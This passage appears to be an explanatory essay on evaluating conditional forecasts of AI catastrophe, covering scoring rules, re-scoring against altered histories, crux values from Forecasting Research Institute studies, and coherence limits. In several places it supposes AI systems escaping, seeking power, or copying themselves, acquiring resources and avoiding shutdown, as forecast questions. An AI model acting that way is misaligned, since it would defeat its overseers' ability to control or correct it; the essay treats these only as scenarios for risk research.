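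To show the effect, Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a part that a forecaster could know and a random part with twice the variance. A perfect forecaster predicted the knowable part, and an "extremist" always predicted 2.5 more than that. Across all observations, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. But on the largest 5% of observations, the perfect forecaster's average error was 1.35 and the extremist's was 1.16. An observation is usually in the top 5% because its random part was large, so even the best possible forecast tends to be too low for these observations.

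The same thing can happen with conditional forecasts. If one of ten escapes by AI systems ends in disaster, a forecaster who gave each escape a 10% chance of disaster has an average Brier penalty of 0.09, and one who gave each a 60% chance has 0.34, so the 10% forecaster did better. If an inquiry looks only at the escape that ended in disaster, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.16, which favors the 60% forecaster.

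A judge can avoid this by grouping forecasts by what the forecaster said. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket. If a manager picks out the items that sold nothing on a given day, the forecasts for them will all have been too high, because nobody can predict negative sales. The manager should instead take the items with a forecast of about ten sales and check whether they sold ten on average. For conditional forecasts, a judge would take every branch where the condition occurred and the forecaster said about 10%, and check whether the outcome followed about one time in ten. Leaving out the branches whose conditions failed is legitimate because the forecaster's 10% applied only to cases where the condition holds.

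For judges who care mainly about extremes, Lerch and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules that put extra weight on extreme values when forecasts give a full range of probabilities. They saw no obvious equivalent for single-number forecasts, but *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) supplies one. With either method, judges must average the scores over all events, including those that weren't extreme.

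### Five forecasts about one election

In 2020, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect forecasts of five American indicators, both assuming that Donald Trump would win that year's presidential election and assuming that he wouldn't. Forecasters submitted their forecasts for the end of 2022 and 2024 between August and November 2020. An Open Philanthropy employee scored the combined forecasts for 2022 in *Some Thoughts on Conditional Forecasts*. Trump lost, so only the forecasts that assumed he would lose could be scored.

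The log scores in this table use a different scale from the one described earlier. A forecast that spreads probability evenly over all allowed values scores zero, and higher scores are better.

| Indicator | Log score | Forecast and result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | 2.88 | Close to the result |
| GDP | 1.44 | Somewhat too low |
| Rank in the World Happiness Report | −1.05 | Average forecast 18.4, result 15 |
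| Share of people of prime working age in a job | −2.38 | About 4 percentage points too low |
| Covid deaths | Minus infinity | Expected 100,000 to 300,000, result 750,000 |

Two of the five forecasts beat chance. The employee suggests that these two were easier because forecasters could extrapolate a trend or look at financial markets, but calls this after-the-fact speculation. The forecast of Covid deaths gave no probability to the number that occurred. Other forecasts at the time were wrong in a similar way, largely because they did not account for the waves that new variants caused.

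The forecasts also hardly distinguished between the two presidents. Only one of the ten pairs of forecasts, covering five indicators on two dates, differed by more than 10% of the allowed range, and six differed by less than 5%. When the two branches have almost the same forecast, scoring the one that occurs is much like scoring an ordinary forecast. The employee cites a Metaculus pair with a larger gap, in which forecasters gave a 37% chance that the United States would restrict computing capacity before 2050 if human-level AI arrived by 2040, and 22% if it didn't. That pair can't be settled for many years.

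Forecasts of the happiness ranking and Covid deaths differed meaningfully between the two branches, but the errors were larger than the differences. Forecasters expected the United States to rank 19.9 under Trump and 18.4 otherwise, a gap of 1.5 places, and they missed the actual rank by 3.4, about twice the gap. For Covid deaths, the error was about 13 times the gap. The employee concludes that if a method's usual error is larger than the difference it finds between two branches, that difference is more likely to be noise.

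That seems too strict, because an error can affect both branches equally. Suppose a crowd expects 200,000 deaths under one president and 240,000 under the other, and the right answers are 750,000 and 790,000. The crowd failed to foresee the new variants, but it is exactly right about the difference between the presidents. A crowd can also be right about the branch that occurs and wrong about the difference, so Hypermind's good score on share prices doesn't show that its forecasters knew what shares would have done under Trump. A judge can check the level of a forecast against the realised branch, but checking the difference requires the other branch too. The five scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they all come from one election and one pandemic.

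Another crowd made a similar forecast that year for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Forecasting the Election's Effect on American Opinion of China* reports that the crowd expected 74% of Americans to have an unfavourable view of China in 2022 if Trump won and 68% if Joe Biden did. Biden won, so the 68% forecast could be scored, but his victory did not test whether the election made a six-point difference.

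Hypermind's remaining questions came due at the end of 2024, but neither Hypermind nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published the results. Such records are even harder to find for AI. Metaculus held a tournament of conditional pairs, the *Conditional Cup* (2023), which ran until the end of 2024, but it doesn't appear to have published an accuracy record for resolved pairs about AI.

### Scoring forecasts against altered histories

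A judge who worries that a verdict depends on how one election or one war turned out can suppose it turned out differently and score the forecasts again. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and co-authors including Karvetski did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts made 25 to 34 years earlier. The forecasts, from 1988 and 1997, were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in the 1997 round, which borders would change. Forecasters gave probabilities for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Only 13 people took part in 1988, four of them experts on nuclear proliferation, and 34 in 1997, eleven of them proliferation experts.

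In the real world, the proliferation experts had an average Brier score of 0.034 on the nuclear questions, against 0.057 for the other forecasters, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. On borders, experts did no better than other forecasters, scoring 0.097 against 0.092.

Tetlock and colleagues then asked which of twelve countries' nuclear histories might plausibly have gone differently. Only Iran seemed to have had at least a moderate chance of a different result. When they re-scored the forecasts as though Iran had become a nuclear power between 2008 and 2022, the experts' advantage rose slightly, to 0.43 standard deviations. When they also counted Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as nuclear powers, everyone's scores became much worse, but the experts still led by 0.36. Forecasts about borders still showed no significant gap between experts and non-experts when re-scored as though Quebec,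 Scotland or Kurdistan had seceded.

The results on nuclear war were different. In 1997 the proliferation experts gave an average probability of 5% to the use of nuclear weapons in combat within 10 years and 11% within 25. The others averaged 13% and 18%. No such war happened by 2022, so the experts had the better Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06. In an imagined history with a nuclear war before 2007, the experts score worse, 0.85 against 0.73. If the war comes between 2007 and 2022, they again score worse, 0.40 against 0.37.

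As Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, this reversal is a matter of logic, because whoever gave the lower probability to an event must lose if it happens. The re-scoring is informative because it separates verdicts that rest on many outcomes from those that depend on one. The proliferation experts had correctly distinguished more dangerous countries from less dangerous ones across dozens of questions, so changing the answer for Iran made little difference. But their advantage on nuclear war depended on a single event not occurring.

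Re-scoring can't show how much weight an altered history deserves. If we treat each group as one forecaster giving its average chance of war over the 25 years, the experts' forecast is 11% and the others' is 18%. The lower forecast has the better expected Brier score if the true chance was below 14.5%, the midpoint, and the higher forecast does if it was above. A judge therefore needs an opinion about the chance of war, which is what the two groups disagreed on. Peace is weak evidence about which group was right, because the experts gave it an 89% chance and the others 82%.

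Tetlock and colleagues recommend the log score for catastrophes, so that forecasters have more to lose by dismissing them. If a disaster occurs, the Brier penalties for having said 1% and 0.01% are 0.98 and 1.00, while the log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The researchers couldn't make much use of this difference in their own data, because forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. On nuclear proliferation and borders, 65% of the answers were zero, which the researchers had to change to 1% to avoid infinite penalties. If the disaster doesn't occur, the log scores for forecasts of 1% and 0.01% are −0.01 and −0.0001, so the forecaster who dismissed the danger scores very slightly better.

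## What does the crux value of a question measure?

A question's crux value measures how much a forecaster expects its answer to change their forecast of U. It is calculated entirely from probabilities that the forecaster can give today, so it covers branches that will never occur as easily as those that will. Scoring rules can't be used until an outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute, which calls crux value the value of information (VOI), has used it in two studies to find out what people's forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on.

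A question has a high crux value for someone who is unsure of the answer and would change their forecast of U a lot on learning it. Whether computers will still exist in 2030 has almost no crux value, because forecasters are already nearly certain of the answer. Whether a disaster will happen may also have little crux value if a forecaster gives it a one-in-a-million chance, even if learning that it will happen would multiply their estimate of U by ten.

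### From probabilities to a single number

Suppose a forecaster gives U a 10% chance and c a 20% chance, and would raise U to 30% if c occurred. These three numbers determine the forecast for U if c does not occur. The probability of both c and U is 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, which leaves 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04 for U without c. Dividing this by 0.80, the probability that c does not occur, gives 5%. In both studies, the researchers asked for the first three numbers and calculated the fourth.

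To measure how far each answer would move the forecast, McCaslin and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a forecast that moves from q to r, it is

KL(r‖q) = r log(r/q) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − q)).

This is a gain in log score. Someone who has come to believe r expects to do better by this amount if they report r instead of sticking with q. VOI is the average gain over the two possible answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each one is:

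VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c)‖P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c)‖P(U)).

Using base-2 logarithms, moving from 10% to 30% is worth 0.222 bits and moving from 10% to 5% is worth 0.024 bits. So the VOI is 0.20 × 0.222 + 0.80 × 0.024 = 0.064 bits.

The crux value of 0.064 bits can be compared with the value of the most useful thing the forecaster could learn, which is whether U will happen. For someone who gives U a 10% chance, learning this is worth 0.469 bits. This is the entropy of the forecast, a measure of uncertainty that is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Dividing 0.064 by 0.469 gives 14%, which McCaslin and colleagues call the percentage of the maximum. The forecaster expects the answer about c to remove about 14% of their uncertainty about U.

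But that is only an average. If c occurs, the forecaster goes from 10% to 30% and becomes less sure whether U will happen, so the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 0.881. If c doesn't occur, the entropy falls to 0.286. The weighted average of the two is 0.405, which is 0.064 below the starting point, so becoming less certain after bad news isn't a sign of a mistake. A technical note by McCaslin and colleagues equates the divergence on the "yes" branch with the fall in entropy on that branch, but here the divergence is 0.222 and the entropy rises by 0.412. The two are equal only when averaged over both branches.

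### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could suggest more informative questions than the ones people already discuss on forecasting platforms. Their project, from the first interviews to the final ratings, ran from May 2022 to October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for U and then described an event that would raise it a lot, usually one that could happen by 2030. Most also described warning signs for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They later regretted not asking how likely each event was, because calculating a crux value requires that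 probability.

A team of writers then turned the experts' ideas into 75 questions precise enough to settle, which sometimes changed the ideas a good deal. One expert's warning sign was the development of advanced AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as the researcher Joe Carlsmith had defined it. The finished question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

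At 20 minutes each, 75 questions would have taken every forecaster 25 hours. So eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%, first spent about one minute on each question. Five people who worked with the researchers and knew the experts' views well stood in for the experts at this stage. The researchers used these quick ratings to choose most of the 13 questions for a longer survey. They also included two popular Metaculus questions and, to check the quick ratings, two picked at random from those that both groups had ranked in the bottom half.

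The same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions and were prompted to revise any answers that broke the rules of probability. Eleven experts each answered three or six of the questions, chosen at random, so each question had only four to six expert answers. On average, the experts gave U a 16.8% chance and the superforecasters gave it 0.25%. In a later round, seven of the superforecasters rated another eight popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold and another two from the interviews.

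For 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would appear about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

The highest-scoring popular question, at 0.28% of the maximum, was whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Two others, whether an AI could make a high-quality film to order in 2028 and whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess, had scores that rounded to zero. Many people wanted to forecast these questions, but the superforecasters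 thought the answers would tell them almost nothing about extinction.

The comparison favours the interviews. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, people who write questions for forecasting platforms aren't usually looking for signs of extinction, so it isn't surprising that people who were looking did better. The interview questions also weren't a fair sample of the 75, because the researchers had picked most of them for their high ratings, which came partly from the same superforecasters. The result is good evidence for interviewing experts and then filtering their ideas, but it doesn't show that a typical interview question is nine times better.

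### How stable are the ratings?

The table gives the average percentage of the maximum for six of the questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems restrict many people's money, votes or movement by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI systems buy goods and services on their own by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.98% |
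| Developers have to shut down an expensive, power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| AI spending is very high by 2070 and signs for safety are poor | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The question in the first row ranked first for 2030 in both groups, but one superforecaster accounted for most of its 3.55%. This person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised U from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which comes to 25% of the maximum. Without that answer, the average would be about 0.5% and the question would drop from first to fifth. The other seven thought the event more likely, but three of them wouldn't have changed their forecast, and one would have lowered it.

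A 0.5% chance of the event times a 10% chance of extinction if it happens is 0.05%, half of this superforecaster's total of 0.1%. The forecaster therefore thought that half of the risk of extinction from AI lay in futures where a 1-in-200 event occurs. Crux values can reveal this kind of concentration, which the 0.1% alone does not. Someone who disagrees can now ask why so much of the risk is there, and whether the forecaster really believes it.

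There is some reason to doubt it. In the one-minute round two months earlier, the same person's answers put this question at only 1.8% of the maximum. Their value for the pathogen question fell from 43% in that round to 1.2% in the longer survey. The writers hadn't finished the pathogen question by the first round, which may explain the fall, but the wording of the other question hadn't changed.

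For most of the 2030 questions, crux values from the filter predicted those from the longer survey poorly. Across all the superforecasters, the correlation between the two sets of values was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.31. One question asked whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, would double every two years. Its crux value was zero for every superforecaster in the first round, but it ranked second in the longer survey.

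For the questions about 2050 to 2070, the correlation was 0.99. Much of that correlation probably comes from one person, who both times gave an extremely high value to a question about AI systems accidentally killing more than a million people. Five of the eight raters were individually very consistent, but the correlations for the questions with low scores were only 0.1 to 0.4.

The people standing in for the experts did worse. On the 2030 questions, they tended to give higher ratings where the experts gave lower ones. A question about AI systems buying things on their own, one of two picked at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts. There may be better questions among the 62 from the interviews that got only a quick rating.

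The experts and superforecasters also seemed to want different evidence. Both groups valued questions about concrete harm, but the experts valued questions about alignment much more than the superforecasters did. They differed most on the last question in the table, which was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average have multiplied their risk estimate by 1.5, while the superforecasters would have multiplied theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of an aligned AGI as a sign that no AGI of any kind existed, and so there was less to worry about.

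So few people answered that no difference between individual questions within either group was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Overall, though, the experts found questions about 2050 to 2070 more informative than those about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum versus 0.63%, p = .043). So if these experts have predicted their own reactions correctly, the next few years won't change their minds much.

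### Can a crux bring two people closer?

The institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), looked directly at what divides people who worry about AI from people who worry much less. It brought together eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, including AI safety researchers. This time U was an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. At the start, the median skeptic gave this a 0.10% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

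For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, argued online and met for video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but they still disagreed. The skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, which had little to do with the discussion.

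The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, events that might settle the matter if arguments didn't. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four others. Nearly all of these questions were due to resolve by 2030.

To find out which questions would bring the groups together, the researchers needed a measure that covers two people at once. Their value of discrimination (VOD) starts from how much the two disagree about U. If one gives it probability a and the other b, their disagreement is

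D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a).

This adds together what each would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast, if the other were right. VOD is the disagreement today minus the disagreement expected once the answer to c is known:

VOD = D now − [p × D if c + (1 − p) × D if not c].

Here p is a compromise between the two people's forecasts of c. The researchers convert both forecasts to odds, multiply them and take the square root. VOD is positive if the two people expect to disagree less and negative if they expect to disagree more.

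A question can be a good crux for each of two people and still be expected to increase their disagreement. Suppose the forecaster who puts U at 10% disagrees with a skeptic who puts it at 1%. The skeptic also gives c a 20% chance, and would put U at 4% with c and 0.25% without it. The question's crux value is 14% of the maximum for the forecaster and 15% for the skeptic. Their disagreement is now 0.311 bits. It would rise to 0.874 if c occurred and fall to 0.209 if it didn't, for an expected value of 0.342, about a tenth more than now.

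The gap between these two forecasters is 9 percentage points today. It would be 26 if c happens and 4.75 if it doesn't, which again averages 9 when weighted by the probability of c, because each person's overall forecast is already an average of their two conditional ones. If their forecasts are coherent, the expected gap in percentage points can be smaller than today's only if they disagree about how likely c is. The cruxes that look best for settling a disagreement about 2100 therefore tend to include a disagreement about whether some earlier event will happen, and forecasts of that event can be scored.

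The best crux for bringing the groups together was of this kind. The question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median skeptic 1%. The median skeptic's forecast for U would be 1% if it happened and 0.1% if it didn't. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress went by without such a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a pair made up of the median member of each group, the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

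Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't seem to depend on anything the participants thought they might see by 2030. They may have missed a better question, and the study didn't test whether several surprises together might have a larger effect. The two studies also aren't independent, because the superforecasters who rated the interview questions all took part in this project too, and the experts overlapped substantially.

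Individual participants did find questions that mattered to them. The median person's best crux was worth 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the skeptics. For example, a question would be worth about 5.3% to someone with a 25% forecast who gave the event a 20% chance, and who would lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The two groups' best questions mostly differed. The concerned participants cared about alignment research and war between major powers, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and signs of AI systems seeking power. Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average more than 4% from 2023 to 2030.

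For the skeptics, the question with the highest median value was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk. Among the concerned group's questions about 2030, the top one was whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably expected their peers to change their minds only if surprising new evidence came along, although participants may simply defer to their peers. Expecting such evidence is a sensible reason to treat peers' opinions as a crux, but it doesn't identify the evidence, so a judge can learn little from these answers about a forecaster's reasoning about AI.

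Using the percentage of the maximum instead of raw VOI can also reverse a comparison. The question about superforecasters changing their minds had a median VOI about twice as high for the concerned group as for the skeptics. But its median percentage of the maximum was nearly three times as high for the skeptics, because they had so little uncertainty to remove. The percentage is useful for comparing what two people's views depend on, but it doesn't measure how far either person's view would move.

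### When a high value means little

Crux values help identify what a view depends on and which questions to ask next. For example, two people can skip discussing economic growth if it wouldn't change either one's mind about extinction. Crux values also commit a forecaster in advance to a reaction that others can check later, which the institute hopes to do when the first questions resolve in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues would like forecasting platforms to sort their questions by measures like VOI, which none had done by their 2024 study.

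A high crux value doesn't require good reasoning, and a forecaster can raise it by exaggerating, without having learned anything new about AI. Suppose the person at 10% thinks that c would raise U to 30%, but reports 45%. The implied forecast without c falls to 1.25%, and the forecasts are still consistent, since 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.0125 = 0.10. VOI triples from 0.064 to 0.193 bits, rising from 14% to 41% of the maximum. If the person reports 50%, the highest value that the other numbers allow, VOI reaches 57% of the maximum.

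A proper scoring rule would discourage exaggeration, but only once the forecast of U can be scored, which in these studies means 2100. The survey respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate, because McCaslin and colleagues paid them a fixed sum and hadn't yet invented the percentage measure. People would have a reason if a platform paid them according to the crux values they reported. A safer scheme would pay question writers based on other people's ratings.

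Honest mistakes can inflate the measure too. Suppose c has no bearing on U, so its crux value should be zero. A forecaster who gives U a 10% chance and c a 20% chance misjudges P(U | c) by five percentage points. The question then appears to be worth 1.0% of the maximum if they say 15%, or 1.2% if they say 5%. VOI is never negative, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. The experts' average for the 2030 questions was only 0.63%, which small errors could produce even if the questions had no bearing on U.

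VOI also leaves out the direction of the change. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why experts thought that a warning shot (an incident that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic) would make extinction more likely, when it might also frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that AI systems restricting people's lives might not provoke the same response as AI systems killing people.

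A question in the other study was about killings in two AI disasters of increasing size. In the hour-long version, the concerned group's median forecast for U was 17% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't, so the disasters counted as evidence that humanity would survive in the long run. In the ten-minute version, the forecasts were 37% if they happened and 23% if they didn't, so the disasters counted as evidence against survival. Differences between the two versions might account for some of this change. But the median crux values were almost the same, at 0.22% and 0.18% of the maximum, and didn't show that the effect on the group's forecast had changed direction.

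People may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI that resists being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture something harmless that meets the definition on a technicality. The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found has this problem. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary couldn't tell whether avoiding shutdown meant running copies on servers rented from several cloud companies or breaking into secure private computing clusters, which would be much harder. Two forecasters who read the dispute-relevant question differently could agree about every fact and still give it very different crux values.

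The formula doesn't account for whether the forecaster is right about the connection between c and U. Someone who thought that rain in Paris on New Year's Day would triple the risk of extinction, and gave rain a 20% chance, would get the same 14% as the forecaster in the first example. A careful person who thinks disaster could happen in dozens of unrelated ways might have no crux with a value above 1%. To tell these people apart, a judge has to ask why the answer would change their forecast.

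Crux values are also a poor guide to which unscored forecasts most need checking, because they give less weight to unlikely conditions. Rosenberg and colleagues recognise this and keep a separate list of "red flags", events that would greatly alarm someone however unlikely they are. In the hour-long version of the question about two escalating disasters, the median skeptic gave the disasters a 0.25% chance. The median forecast for U was 1.3% if they happened and 0.1% if they didn't. The question's median value to the skeptics was 0.01% of the maximum, so it would rank near the bottom of any list of cruxes. But if the disasters did happen, a government would badly want to know whether the 1.3% was well founded.

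## How tightly do unconditional forecasts constrain an unscored branch?

The median skeptic forecast a 1.3% risk of catastrophe if the two escalating AI disasters happened. Nobody will be able to score that forecast if the disasters never happen. But the skeptics also estimated how likely the disasters were and how likely catastrophe was overall, and those two estimates limit what the conditional forecast can be.

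U can happen with c or without it, so

P(U) = P(c) × P(U | c) + P(not c) × P(U | not c).

This is the law of total probability, the rule behind the 3.6% in the escape example. Suppose a judge knows only P(U) and P(c). The forecast for the other branch, P(U | not c), could be anything from 0 to 1. If it is 0, all of the risk lies in the branch with c, and P(U | c) takes its highest possible value:

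P(U | c) ≤ P(U) / P(c).

If it is 1, P(U | c) takes its lowest possible value:

P(U | c) ≥ (P(U) − P(not c)) / P(c).

A cap above 100% or a floor below 0% excludes nothing, because no probability can go there anyway.

In the escape example, the forecaster gives U 3.6% and an escape 20%, so the cap is 18% and the conditional forecast of 10% is allowed. The floor matters only when P(U) and P(c) add up to more than 100%. Someone who thinks extinction is 90% likely and an escape 40% likely must give U at least a 75% chance if a system escapes. Few people are that pessimistic, so usually only the cap matters in AI-risk forecasting.

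The median skeptic gave the disasters a 0.25% chance and catastrophe about a 0.1% chance overall. If one person had given both answers, their forecast of catastrophe given the disasters could be at most about 40%. The 1.3% forecast is within that limit, but so is one thirty times as high.

The check is stricter for likelier conditions. The superforecasters in the conditional-trees study gave U an average of 0.25%, and gave a 16% chance that AI systems would restrict many people's money, votes or movement by 2030. A single person with those views could put U at no more than 1.6% if the restrictions came about. A judge could call a forecast of 5% from this person for that case a mistake without waiting for 2030 or 2100. The experts gave U about 17%, which would set no cap if they also gave the restrictions a 16% chance. They gave the restrictions 37%, so the cap is about 45%.

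The table shows the forecasts for U that are open to someone at each group's average, for conditions of different rarity.

| Chance of c | U at 0.25% overall: range if c occurs | U at 17% overall: range if c occurs | U at 17% overall: range if c doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% to 0.5% | 0% to 34% | 0% to 34% |
| 16% | 0% to 1.6% | 0% to 100% | 1.2% to 20.2% |
| 3% | 0% to 8.3% | 0% to 100% | 14.4% to 17.5% |
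| 0.16% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 16.9% to 17.0% |

The last row is a branch that needs four events in a row, each with a 20% chance. It is less likely than even the superforecasters' U, so they could give any probability on that branch without contradicting themselves. Rare branches usually go unscored, so the check constrains forecasts least where a judge has little else to go on. It tightly constrains forecasts on the opposite branch, which will probably be scored anyway.

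If a judge also asks for P(U | not c), the law of total probability determines P(U | c) exactly from that number, P(U) and P(c). When c is rare, though, rounding can change the result a lot. Suppose someone gives U a 10% chance overall, c a 3% chance, and U a 9% chance if c doesn't occur. Then P(U | c) has to be (0.10 − 0.97 × 0.09) / 0.03, or about 42%. If the same person had rounded the 9% up to 10%, P(U | c) would have to be 10%.

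### Going over the cap

McCaslin and colleagues asked for three numbers and calculated the fourth, so their forecasters could contradict themselves only by going outside the limits. Many did at first, committing the conjunction fallacy: their answers implied that c and U were more likely to happen together than U was to happen at all. The survey software multiplied P(c) by P(U | c) and, if the result wasn't below P(U), prompted the forecaster to revise. It did this only once per question, and the researchers later contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent.

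The prompt can't show which number is wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives U a 0.1% chance, c a 5% chance, and U a 10% chance if c occurs. The last two numbers imply a 0.5% chance that both c and U happen, which is five times the chance given for U. The forecaster can fix this by raising U above 0.5%, cutting c below 1%, or cutting the conditional forecast below 2%. The software would accept any of these, but only the last changes the forecast for the branch that may never be scored. A forecaster who stops just inside the limit also implies, perhaps without noticing, that nearly all the risk of U comes through c and that U is almost impossible otherwise.

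Because the software pushed people towards coherence, a judge can't tell from their final answers how carefully they had thought. Their first answers, and which number they chose to change, would be better evidence.

### What averages hide

Dividing the cap by P(U) gives a limit on relative risk, the factor by which c multiplies the forecast for U:

P(U | c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c).

If a condition has a 16% chance, the relative risk can be at most 6.25. The superforecasters' average relative risk for the question about AI systems restricting people's lives was 13, which no one with coherent forecasts could combine with a 16% chance.

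The explanation is the superforecaster who would have gone from 0.1% to 10%, a relative risk of 100. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance, so the limit on the relative risk was 200 and the cap on the conditional forecast was 20%. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18%, and their average relative risk was about 1. Across all eight, the average relative risk was therefore (100 + 7 × 1) / 8, or about 13, and the average chance was (0.5% + 7 × 18%) / 8, or about 16%. One person accounts for almost all of the average relative risk but almost none of the average chance.

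Averages can also hide a contradiction. Suppose one person gives U 1%, c 50%, and U 4% if c occurs. These forecasts are incoherent because they imply a 2% chance of both U and c, which is more than the 1% given for U alone. If another person gives 9%, 10% and 6%, the averages are 5%, 30% and 5%, which are coherent. A judge therefore has to check each person's numbers separately.

One way to combine coherent individual forecasts that always gives a coherent result is to average everyone's probability for c, average everyone's probability for both c and U, and then divide the second average by the first. This weights each person's conditional forecast by the probability they gave c. The superforecaster who gave c a 0.5% chance gets about 0.4% of the total weight, so their conditional forecast of 10% adds only 0.04 percentage points to the group's forecast, compared with 1.25 points in a simple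 average. A good argument for these weights is that c, if it occurs, will have surprised that person far more than the others. But the weights give almost no influence to the one superforecaster who thought c would be a grave warning.

### Sixteen scenarios

Between February and May 2024, seven of the superforecasters filled in a complete tree with four conditions. These were the restrictions on people's lives, the feasibility of extinction-level pathogens, AI systems accidentally killing more than a million people without an effective response, and developers having to shut down a power-seeking AI. The forecasters estimated the probability of each of the sixteen combinations, and the probability of U given each one. McCaslin and colleagues made sure that each person's probabilities for the sixteen combinations added up to 100%, and showed each person the overall forecast for U that their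 answers implied.

A tree like this can't be inconsistent on its own, because any sixteen conditional forecasts combine into some overall forecast of U. It tests consistency only when someone compares that result with a forecast of U that the same forecaster gave directly.

The group's implied forecast was 0.94%, nearly four times the 0.25% from July 2023. Two people had raised their forecasts substantially, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, and the remaining five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have been reacting to events in the intervening months, or that thinking through the scenarios may have changed their minds.

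If the exercise caused the change, the two forecasters had left something out of their original forecasts of U, and a judge who used those forecasts to cap their conditional ones would have set the caps about four times too low. If the news caused it, the change is not evidence about their earlier reasoning. The five forecasters who didn't change their forecasts can't show which explanation is right, because they had seen the same news and done the same exercise. A comparison group that updated its forecasts of U without seeing the scenarios might have shown this.

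The two changes also don't seem to account for the whole rise. Eight forecasts with an average of 0.25% add up to 2 percentage points, so seven of them average at most 0.29%. The changes add 3.5 points in total, which raises the average of the seven by 0.5 points, to about 0.8%. The rest may have come about because the researchers averaged the scenario probabilities and the conditional forecasts separately before multiplying them.

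In an invented example, one forecaster gives a scenario a 1% chance and puts U at 10% if it happens. Another gives the scenario a 39% chance and puts U at 0.1% if it happens. Both think U is impossible if the scenario doesn't happen, so their overall forecasts for U are 0.1% and 0.04%. The average probability of the scenario is 20%, and the average probability of U given the scenario is 5.05%. Multiplying these averages gives 1.0%, about ten times the higher of the two overall forecasts.

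The superforecasters' combined tree gives a 2.8% chance that the pathogens become feasible and the accidental deaths occur, and puts U at 6.2% if both happen. The risk is 10.7 times the overall risk if all four conditions come true and 0.3 times the overall risk if none do. These numbers are coherent, but they may not describe what any of the seven forecasters believed.

### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

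A contradiction proves that at least one number is wrong. Whether people who contradict themselves less are also more accurate is an empirical question, and researchers have mostly studied it to combine forecasts better. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd and colleagues, 2008) addresses the problem that experts may be incoherent and may not answer every question, which simple averaging can't handle well. One remedy, which *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* credits to Osherson and Vardi, is to replace everyone's forecasts with the coherent set that requires the smallest total squared change.

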